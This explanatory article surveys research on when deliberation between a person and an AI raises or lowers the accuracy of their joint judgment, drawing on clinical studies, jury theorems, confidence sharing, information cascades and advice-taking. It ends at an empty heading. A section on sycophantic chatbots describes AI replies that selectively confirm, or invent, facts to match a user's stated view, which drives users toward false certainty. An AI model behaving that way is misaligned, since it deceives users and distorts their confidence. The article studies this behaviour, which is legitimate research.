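# When deliberation between a human and an AI improves or degrades the accuracy of their joint judgment

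## What it means for a person and an AI to judge better together

People increasingly work out answers with an AI system. A doctor might use a chatbot to discuss a diagnosis, an analyst to discuss a forecast, and an editor to discuss whether a claim is true. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science study whether the resulting answers are right more often than those either party would have given alone. Sometimes they are, but the exchange can also lower accuracy.

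Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient at a Boston emergency department with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, who improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was not working. A reasoning model from OpenAI, working from the medical records, correctly pointed instead to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. Researchers ran the model after the hospital had treated the patient. Had they run it during treatment, the doctors could have combined its opinion with their own in several ways.

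Under advice, the doctor sees "heart inflammation from lupus" on a screen, perhaps with an explanation, and accepts or rejects it. In deliberation, the doctor and the model exchange reasons. The doctor explains why the medication seems to be the cause, the model points to the lupus entry, the doctor asks which findings would distinguish the two explanations, and either can revise its answer. Under independent aggregation, the doctor and the model each commit to a diagnosis without seeing the other's. A rule then combines the two, for instance by following whichever of them is more confident or by calling in a second doctor when they differ.

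Most AI decision aids offer advice. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) object that a person who agrees with half of the AI's reasoning can still only accept or reject the advice as a whole. Their alternative breaks a decision into dimensions, such as a university applicant's academic record or research ability, asks the person for a view on each, and opens a discussion where the AI's view differs. They expected this to be worth the effort mainly on cases that are hard for both the person and the AI, and chose test cases on which people and AI were right only about 50 to 55% of the time.

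Human and AI judgments can also be made independently and combined statistically, which takes much less effort than discussion. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that the gains from this approach are well documented, while researchers understand far less about when people gain from interacting with AI output. A doctor who has read the model's answer may start to share its mistakes, so discussion has to convey enough good reasons to make up for that.

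### Augmentation and synergy

"Better together" can mean more accurate than the person alone, or more accurate than the better of the two working alone. Reports of success often don't distinguish these meanings. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first "augmentation" and the second "synergy", which other authors call "complementarity". Both compare accuracy alone, the share of questions that the person or the AI gets right without the other, with joint accuracy, the share of final answers that are right after both have contributed.

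An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues recount shows the difference between augmentation and synergy. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The 14-point improvement over people alone is augmentation, but there was no synergy because the AI alone was 4 points more accurate than the two together. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone reached 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is both augmentation and synergy. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, but two tasks cannot settle that hypothesis.

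The right measure depends on who is allowed to make the decision. If the law requires a hospital to leave a decision to a doctor, the hospital needs to know about augmentation, which is whether the AI makes the doctor more accurate. If the AI could decide alone, accuracy is a reason to keep the person involved only when there is synergy, meaning that the two together are more accurate than either alone. On average, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled showed augmentation but not synergy.

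### Corrections and losses

Joint accuracy is a net figure. Behind it lie some wrong answers that the exchange put right and some right answers that it spoiled. Let A be the person's accuracy before the exchange. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the loss rate, k, is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. Of the right answers, A(1 − k) survive. The wrong answers make up 1 − A of the total and contribute (1 − A)c new right ones. Adding the two gives

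accuracy after = A + (1 − A)c − Ak

so the exchange helps only if (1 − A)c exceeds Ak. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same equation for language models that revise an answer, and points out that it is an exact piece of accounting and not an empirical model: it holds for any set of questions with an answer before and an answer after. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had earlier split AI self-correction along the same lines, into keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones.

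Suppose an exchange corrects 40% of a person's wrong answers (c = 0.40) and spoils 10% of their right ones (k = 0.10). A novice with an initial accuracy of A = 0.55 gets 45 of every 100 answers wrong. The exchange corrects 18 of these and spoils 5.5 of the 55 right ones, raising accuracy to 67.5%. An expert with A = 0.85 has only 15 wrong answers to correct. The same exchange corrects 6 and spoils 8.5 right ones, so accuracy falls from 85% to 82.5%. The exchange improves accuracy only when A is below c/(c + k), which is 80% here. Equivalently, c must be more than A/(1 − A) times as large as k. Reitich shows that this multiple rises from 3 for someone who starts at 75% accuracy to 19 for someone who starts at 95%.

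When people start with low accuracy, they have room for large gains. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, only 12% of physicians answered the opening triage question correctly before they had AI assistance, and many of the trial's gains in accuracy came from that one question.

Holding c and k fixed is a simplification. An expert may reject bad advice more readily than a novice, which would lower k, but the AI may also be least helpful on the questions an expert gets wrong, which would lower c. The rates also depend on both parties. When Reitich gave one language model's worked solutions to another on 500 arithmetic problems, 32 wrong answers became right and 114 right answers became wrong. When the two models swapped roles, 263 wrong answers became right and 10 right answers became wrong.

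Clinical data show how differently the same equation can play out. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, print counts from seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and then decided. Two of them yield these rates:

| | Clinicians first (A) | Correction rate (c) | Loss rate (k) | Clinicians after advice | AI alone |
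|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 21% | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 44% | 9% | 80% | 73% |

The endoscopists changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the rate of the clinicians reading electrocardiograms. They still scored above both baselines, because they corrected twice as large a share of their errors and worked with an AI weaker than themselves. A low rate of such losses is weak evidence of a good exchange on its own, because a person who always ignores the AI has a rate of zero.

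### Reliance and calibration

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice from an AI, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Both are easiest to see when the person and the AI initially disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these disagreements into four outcomes. A person who was right can keep their answer or switch to the AI's wrong one, and a person who was wrong can switch to the AI's correct answer or keep their own.

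In the electrocardiogram study, clinicians were wrong and the AI right in 173 of 840 decisions, and in 102 of those the clinicians kept their wrong answer. They were right and the AI wrong in 83 decisions, and switched to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of those. If they had always sided with whichever party was right, their accuracy would have been 80% instead of 66%. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which people working with a strong AI lose the habit of correcting it, and they warn of users who rely on the AI too much, but their own counts fit that warning badly. In all four of their studies without synergy, clinicians who started out wrong rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it, and underreliance accounted for most of the accuracy they lost.

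*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from the AI, and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. But when one AI endorsed a team's wrong answer, the share of missed opportunities rose to 64.5%.

Accuracy can also rise without the person getting better at telling good advice from bad, and the gain still counts as augmentation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested richer ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. The share of trials on which participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because they followed the AI more often. This helped because the AI was usually right; with a worse AI, it would have lowered their accuracy.

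To know when to yield, the person and the AI each need some sense of how likely they are to be right. Their stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often they are right, so about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence should be correct. Exchanges between them can make their confidence less calibrated. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction raised their accuracy, and then adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

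Calibration alone is not enough for a good exchange. An AI that is right 66% of the time and attaches 66% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the user cannot tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. The AI's confidence also needs to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more accurate people working with the AI were compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

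### What a study has to record

To measure whether a person and an AI judge better together, researchers need the person's answer before the exchange, the true answer, and the AI's accuracy on the same questions without the person. Many studies lack one of the three.

Unless a study records each first answer, its total scores can't show how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Reitich re-examined a published result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and its score fell from 191 right to 183. GPT-4 could have corrected no answers and spoiled 8, corrected all 9 wrong answers and spoiled 17, or done anything in between. A separate control group that works without AI can supply A, and so reveal augmentation, but it cannot show whose answers changed.

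*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. But asking people to commit to an answer first is also a known technique for making them rely less on AI, as Ma and colleagues note, so recording that answer changes the reliance being measured. Some of the change between the first and second answers may also have nothing to do with the AI. In the colorectal study, nearly a quarter of the corrections came on decisions where the AI was wrong too, which suggests that some came from taking a second look.

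Without an independent way to establish the correct answer, a study can only measure how often the human and the AI agree. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* discusses 102,059 virtual doctor's visits in which clinicians saw the AI's list of diagnoses before choosing and picked one from it 84.2% of the time. An excellent AI could produce that rate, but so could a bad one that is persuasive. Knowing the correct answer is also of limited use if the AI makes no errors during the study. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* gave physicians only correct AI output on chest X-rays, so it could not detect overreliance.

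Comparing a human-AI team with the AI alone shows whether the team achieves synergy or only augmentation. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, observe that studies in which human-AI teams beat individuals often leave out this comparison. In the research behind the lupus case, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of the model and physicians separately but not together. At the first emergency-room assessment, the model named the exact or a very close diagnosis in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for two experienced physicians. It is unknown whether the Boston team would have accepted the model's lupus suggestion or led the model to drop it.

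A trial with 70 clinicians came close to meeting all three requirements. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had one group answer diagnostic cases first and then consult an AI that compared the two assessments and invited discussion. Average scores rose from 75% to 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable, so the trial shows augmentation and gives no sign of synergy. On final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. (Graders awarded points, not simply right or wrong, so these are looser cousins of corrections and losses.)

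The same trial shows that seeing a clinician's answers can contaminate the baseline for the AI working alone. The AI had instructions to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answers. But in a sample of cases where the clinician had answered first, the AI's "independent" list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI had answered first. Everett and colleagues took their AI-alone scores from the group in which the AI had answered first.

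### Why it matters for supervising AI

Developers also train models on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better, and organisations rely on people to check AI output before anyone acts on it. If a person consults an AI while judging and switches from a correct judgment to a wrong one, the model may be trained on that mistake, or an error the person had already caught may get through. Judging is harder when the AI knows more than the person, who then has no answer key. Researchers therefore study this situation with questions whose answers they do know. Their tests include debate, where two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, and consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer that may be wrong.

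## What mathematical models predict about combining two judgments

Mathematicians and economists worked out how fallible judgments combine long before people could consult an AI. Most of their models describe groups of people, but the models apply to any two judges whose errors meet their assumptions.

### Why independent errors cancel

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a theorem about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the theorem assumes every member is right with the same probability, above one half. It also assumes that members err independently, so one member's mistake on a question makes another's no more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

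If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single judge, because two correct judges outvote one who is wrong.

Now suppose that on half of the questions all three judges rely on the same newspaper article and so give the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time. Voting doesn't help on those questions, so the majority is right on 70% of them and 78.4% of the rest, or 74.2% overall. Adding more judges can bring accuracy close to 100% on the other half, but it stays at 70% where everyone relies on the same article, so overall accuracy cannot exceed 85%.

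Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) recounts a famous case where independence did hold, a contest at a livestock fair in Plymouth. About 800 people privately wrote down their guesses of an ox's weight, and the average was closer to the true weight than the winning guess.

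How much accuracy a group loses to shared errors depends on the pattern of those errors as well as their amount. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises work by Ladha, who showed that the majority's advantage shrinks as votes become more correlated, and by Kaniovski, who showed that the correlation between pairs of voters does not determine the majority's accuracy. In the newspaper example, the votes of any two of the three judges have a correlation of 0.5. Other patterns of error with that correlation, and with each judge still right 70% of the time, give a majority accuracy anywhere from 59.5% to 80.5%. The lowest figure occurs when every split vote favours the wrong answer. Errors can also overlap less than they would by chance. If no two of the three judges ever made a mistake on the same question, the majority would always be right.

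Someone choosing an AI to consult therefore needs to know more than its accuracy. A slightly less accurate AI that errs on different questions from the user may be more useful than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes as the user. The same holds for consulting several AIs. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites a paper on panels of language models titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

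Even when advisers are independent, how much a user should trust the majority depends on the margin of the vote. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. The formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* depends only on the difference in votes between the two sides, so two such advisers who agree are also right 84.5% of the time.

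Voting doesn't help a person and an AI combine their judgments, because every disagreement is a tie. If they break ties by tossing a coin, their joint accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies, regardless of how their errors correlate. For example, a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time are right 75% of the time together. To be more accurate than the better of the two, they need some clue about which one is right when they disagree.

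### What a pair gains by sharing confidence

When two people disagree, their confidence can be a clue to who is right. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested how well people use this clue in a simple visual task. Two people watched two brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the others, and each person privately chose which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

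Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's sensitivity, s, by how sharply their choices shifted from one display to the other as the contrast difference changed. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to the noise in a person's perception. The researchers then compared four models of what partners with sensitivities s1 and s2 might tell each other.

| Model | What the partners use | Sensitivity of the pair |
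|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Their choices only | (s1 + s2)/2 |
| Follow the better | Their choices, and a record of who is usually right | max(s1, s2) |
| Confidence sharing | How sure each is on this trial | (s1 + s2)/√2 |
| Full signal sharing | What each saw and how noisy their perception is | √(s1² + s2²) |

The third formula follows from how the model defines confidence. Let d be the true contrast difference. A person perceives d plus some noise, and their confidence is that perceived value divided by the typical size of their noise. Each person's confidence therefore averages d × s, with noise of size 1. The pair adds the two confidence reports and chooses according to the sign of the sum. The sum averages d(s1 + s2), and because the two noises are independent, their combined size is √(1² + 1²) = √2. The signal-to-noise ratio is d(s1 + s2)/√2, so the pair's sensitivity is (s1 + s2)/√2.

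Two equally sensitive partners are thus √2, or about 1.41, times as sensitive together as either is alone. But if s1 is the better partner's sensitivity, the pair does worse than that partner when (s1 + s2)/√2 < s1, which simplifies to s2 < (√2 − 1)s1. Sharing confidence therefore harms the better partner when the weaker one has less than about 41% of their sensitivity, because the weaker one then contributes as much noise but much less signal.

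Full signal sharing never has this drawback. Sharing only confidence can, because a partner who hears "fairly sure" cannot tell whether it reflects a strong impression from poor eyesight or a weak impression from good eyesight. Bahrami and colleagues (2012) describe two cricket umpires who face this ambiguity when they disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. An umpire who knew both sensitivities could resolve it by multiplying each person's confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding the results, which gives the fourth formula.

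Four experiments tested the models. In the first, 15 pairs with similar sensitivities did better together than their better member did alone, which ruled out the coin flip and following the better partner. The two sharing models predict nearly the same result for similar partners, so the second experiment made some partners unequal. The researchers tested 11 pairs and secretly added visual noise to one partner's display, to both or to neither. Pairs gained when their displays were equally clear or equally noisy, but showed no reliable gain when only one display was noisy. When one partner had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than the better partner alone. Full signal sharing predicts a gain even in those cases, so the results favoured confidence sharing.

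In the third experiment, the members of 14 pairs saw each other's choices and learned the right answer after every trial, but could not talk. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide. These pairs no longer outperformed their better member. In the fourth, 11 pairs talked but never learned the right answers, and they did outperform their better member, so the benefit required communication but not feedback.

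These samples are small, and the case for confidence sharing rests partly on failing to find a difference between its predictions and the data. A later experiment strengthens that case. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2019) gave pairs the same kind of visual task but let them communicate only through linked handles, so each person could feel how hard the other was pushing. Pairs with a sensitivity ratio above 0.4 again outperformed their better member, while the few pairs below 0.4 did worse than their better member. Pairs using the handles settled disagreements in about 3 seconds, compared with about 14 for pairs who talked.

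If pushing a handle works as well as talking, conversation in this task may do little more than convey confidence. Statistical pooling can use confidence without any contact between partners. *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) formed 3,160 virtual pairs from people who had worked alone and took whichever answer was given with more confidence. These pairs were more accurate than their better members, especially when the two performed similarly. According to *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks* (2026), which simulates the Bahrami task with linked neural networks, it is still an open question whether interaction adds anything beyond combining finished guesses. Interaction has more room to help with a diagnosis or a forecast, where one party can point out a fact the other has missed, than with briefly flashed striped patches, which give partners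 nothing to debate.

### Applying the formulas to a person and an AI

Suppose an AI is twice or three times as sensitive as the person using it. With the person's sensitivity set to 1, the formulas give these results:

| | AI's sensitivity 2 | AI's sensitivity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Follow the better | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Confidence sharing | 2.12 | 2.83 |
| Full signal sharing | 2.24 | 3.16 |

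If the AI is twice as sensitive as the person, sharing confidence makes the pair more accurate than the AI alone. If the AI is three times as sensitive, the person falls below the 41% threshold, and the pair is less accurate than the AI alone. For example, on questions that the person would get right 69% of the time, an AI with twice the sensitivity would be right 84% of the time, and the pair 86%. An AI with three times the sensitivity would be right 93% of the time, and the pair 92%. The second pair is still much more accurate than the person alone, so it shows large augmentation but no synergy.

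This is an extrapolation from pairs of people, and it could underestimate or overestimate the accuracy of a human-AI pair. A user who knows the AI's track record can give its confidence more weight, which moves the pair toward full signal sharing. But all of these figures assume independent noise. If the noise has correlation r, the √2 in the confidence-sharing formula grows to √(2(1 + r)). At a ratio of 1:2, a correlation of only 0.125 removes the whole gain over the AI alone. The correlation could easily be higher than that if the person and the AI learned the subject from the same textbooks.

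Experiments with AI partners resemble this setting but don't test the threshold. In *Beyond Accuracy*, people saw an AI's answer and confidence while judging which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation. The AI did not receive the person's confidence, and the person made the final decision alone. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) had people guess the colour of a card, state their confidence, see an AI's confidence and guess again. The study calculated the highest accuracy players could reach if they leaned further toward red whenever their own or the AI's confidence in red rose. This maximum was lower in groups where the AI's confidence was less well aligned with the players' own, although the AI alone was equally accurate in every group. So even users who combine the two confidences sensibly can lose accuracy if the AI expresses its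 confidence in a way that is poorly aligned with theirs.

### When one answer follows another

Bahrami's pairs committed to private answers before they talked, but in many exchanges one party answers after seeing the other's answer. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models a line of people who choose in turn whether to adopt or reject something. Each has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, that points to the right choice with probability p. Each sees the choices of everyone ahead but not their signals, reasons correctly, and flips a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

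*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of the theory, describes a sequence of people that begins with Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann follows her signal, so Bob can infer it from her choice. If his own signal matches, he makes the same choice, and if it conflicts, he flips a coin. Suppose both adopt. Carol knows that Ann's signal favoured adopting and that Bob's probably did too. Together these outweigh her own signal, so she adopts whatever it is. The next person therefore learns nothing about Carol's signal from her choice, and adopts for the same reason she did. So does everyone after that, which is called an information cascade. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out and Carol follows her own signal, as Ann did.

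With signals that are right 70% of the time, the first two people start a correct cascade with probability 59.5% and a wrong one with probability 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases the next two people get a chance to start one. The probability that a long line ends up in a correct cascade is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)] = 1.19 / 1.58 ≈ 75.3%

so about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong answer. A line of any length raises accuracy from 70% to only about 75%. Three people with the same signals who vote independently reach 78.4%.

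A better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. If Ann is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, Bob and everyone after him always defer to her, so the whole line is right 71% of the time. According to the 2021 review, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts still do, including those of the US Navy.

The same logic applies to an AI that answers first. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and two people then answer in turn, each with independent evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each person is more likely to be right by following the AI, even when their own evidence disagrees. But if both do so, their evidence is never used, and the group's accuracy stays at 80%. If all three instead answer independently and take a majority vote, accuracy is 82.6%.

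Cascades depend on coarse answers. If people can state a probability, each person's signal usually shifts the number slightly, and the next person can see the shift. But more answer options do not always help. Bikhchandani and colleagues add a middle option of "one half" to the choice between 0 and 1 and penalise people by the square of their distance from the truth. A person who is 70% sure picks the middle option whichever way their signal points, because 0.7 is closer to 0.5 than to 1. An "unsure" button on an AI tool could hide what people know in the same way.

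The problem disappears if everyone in the line can see the signals behind the earlier choices, because information then keeps accumulating and later people almost always choose correctly. This is the model's best case for deliberation, since giving reasons is a way of revealing signals. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) notes that wrong cascades also do not form if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, because eventually someone holds evidence good enough to outweigh the earlier choices. Even after a wrong cascade forms, a modest new public fact can overturn it, because it rests on the evidence of very few people, however many have joined it.

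Anderson and Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in 1997. Participants took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters had selected, each after privately seeing one ball drawn from it and hearing the earlier guesses. Cascades formed, and Anderson and Holt reported that the data fitted the theory closely. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the effect. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested whether people reasoned as the theory assumes, and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better than the theory did.

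Results from 13 such experiments suggest that people stick to their own evidence too much. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, found that the average participant abandons their own signal only when the odds that it is wrong exceed 2 to 1. To be right as often as possible, they would have to switch whenever the odds exceed 1 to 1. In the 70% example, if Ann and Bob have both adopted and Carol's signal points the other way, the odds that her signal is wrong are only about 1.3 to 1. Under the theory she would follow them, but the average participant would not. Sticking to her own signal makes Carol slightly less accurate but gives everyone after her one more piece of information. It also resembles the underreliance of the clinicians in the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

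### When agreement is only an echo

People in a cascade at least know that those ahead of them may have copied, but a person talking to an AI may not realise that the AI's answer reflects their own. Suppose a person is 70% sure of a claim, and an AI that is right 80% of the time agrees. If the AI judged independently, its agreement should raise the person's confidence to about 90%. The person starts with odds of 7 to 3. The AI is four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one, so its agreement multiplies those odds by 4, giving 28 to 3.

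If the AI merely repeats whatever the person believes, it would have agreed whether or not the person was right, so its agreement provides no evidence and the person should stay at 70%. Moving to 90% would be double counting, because the person would count their own opinion, repeated by the AI, as a second piece of evidence. The answer has not changed, so accuracy remains at 70% while confidence rises by 20 points. The extra confidence can still do harm if it stops a doctor from ordering another test.

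Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose the AI echoes the person half of the time and judges independently the other half. It then agrees with 90% of the person's right answers and 60% of their wrong ones, so its agreement multiplies the odds that the person is right by only 1.5. A person who starts at 70% confidence should rise to about 78%. Disagreement is still as informative as it would be from a fully independent AI, because the AI disagrees only when it has judged independently. If it objects, the same person should drop to about 37% and switch to the AI's answer. Users who know that an AI tends to agree with them should therefore discount its agreement heavily but not its objections.

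An AI can also change its estimate when the user gives an opinion. *BASIL* (2025) measures this by asking a language model for its probabilities before and after, and comparing the shift with the one implied by applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, to the model's own numbers. In its example of sycophancy, a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7, then raises it to 0.95 after being given the user's opinion but no other evidence. A user who sees "95%" cannot tell how much of that figure comes from their own opinion.

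### Rational users and sycophantic chatbots

Two formal models from 2026 describe this feedback over a longer conversation. Both assume the user reasons perfectly, so any failure comes from the exchange rather than from human bias.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who has some evidence and is weighing several hypotheses. The user picks one with a probability equal to their belief in it and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would respond with examples drawn from the real world, and the user would gradually approach the truth. The sycophantic chatbot responds with examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true. The user treats these as independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule.

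Batista and Griffiths prove that a user's belief is the same after the exchange as before, when averaged over the hypotheses the user might have named and the examples the chatbot might have given. But each user becomes increasingly certain of the hypothesis they named. If 100 users are each 70% sure of the truth and 30% sure of an error, about 70 will name the truth and end up nearly certain of it, and about 30 will name the error and end up nearly certain of that. As a group they are no more accurate than before, but all of them are far more confident. In an accompanying experiment, people looking for a hidden number rule found it about five times as often when given random valid examples as when using an ordinary chatbot.

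The chatbot in this model always supplies confirming examples, but *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) lets the degree of sycophancy vary. The user starts out 50% sure that, say, vaccines are safe. In each round, she says "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. An impartial reply reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic reply reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, and may invent it. The user believes that every reply is impartial, so each fact she hears shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of a falsehood once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it.

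Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false view. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. It became significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became convinced of the falsehood, as expected from the previous model, because half had voiced it first. The researchers cite a measured sycophancy rate of roughly 50 to 70% for leading models. A chatbot that made up facts at random also misled some users, but fewer, because its inventions did not follow the user's opinion and so did not build on one another.

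Banning false statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A chatbot that reports only true facts can still choose which of its two facts to mention. If the user has just voiced the false view, an impartial reply supports that view 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot supports it whenever at least one of the two facts does, which is 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time, so most of the facts she hears in reply favour the false view.

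Warning users also helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues modelled an informed user who knows how a chatbot chooses its sycophantic replies but not how often it gives them, and who estimates that rate during the conversation. She reached false certainty much less often than the naive user, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, false certainty became less common because she noticed the sycophancy and stopped learning from the chatbot, which left her confidence near its original 50%.

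The two remedies also combine poorly. With an informed user, the chatbot limited to true facts caused more false certainty than the one that made facts up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect than fabrication. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, so it has no outside evidence to check the selection against.

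## Experiments on advice, influence and discussion among people

For decades before chatbots were available, psychologists studied how people use one another's judgments. In many of their experiments, participants estimate a number, such as the distance between two cities, so that researchers can measure how far they move toward another person's estimate.

### Anchoring

A number that people see just before they answer can pull their answer toward it, even if the number is plainly irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people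 for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring. They argued that people start from the number they are given and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. The starting point can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. When high-school students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, their median answer was 512. Students who saw the same numbers in descending order gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so those who began with 1 × 2 × 3 started from a lower number.

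When two people exchange answers, a person may anchor on the other's answer if they hear it first, or on their own if they have already given one.

### How far people move toward advice

Most experiments on advice use the judge-advisor design. A person, called the judge, estimates a quantity, sees an estimate from an advisor, and then gives a final estimate. Researchers calculate the weight of advice as

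weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates a distance as 300 km, sees advice of 500 km, and settles on 360 km. The judge has moved 60 km of the 200 km towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if the judge ignored the advice, 0.5 if the judge averaged the two estimates, and 1 if the judge adopted the advice.

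*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that judges give advice less weight than their own opinion. They also form a view of an advisor quickly, and a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The weight was 0.48 if the experimenters' description suggested a good advisor, 0.37 if it was neutral, and 0.32 if it suggested a poor one. Because the weight people give advice depends partly on how good the advisor seems, they can underuse accurate advice or follow bad advice.

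The true average may be lower than 0.39. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, and researchers usually record a weight of zero when a judge moves away from the advice. The average also measures the effect of advice rather than deliberation, since participants in 111 of the 129 samples dealt with their advisors through a computer and those in only two met them face to face.

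It is less clear why people favour their own estimates. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) found that people tended to average two estimates when both came from others, but often ignored advice when one of the estimates was their own, even with identical feedback about past accuracy. Neither people's knowledge of their own reasons but not the advisor's, nor a belief that they are better than the advisor, adequately accounted for the difference. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* instead attributes the habit to confidence in one's first answer combined with low trust in the advice.

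### Why averaging two estimates helps

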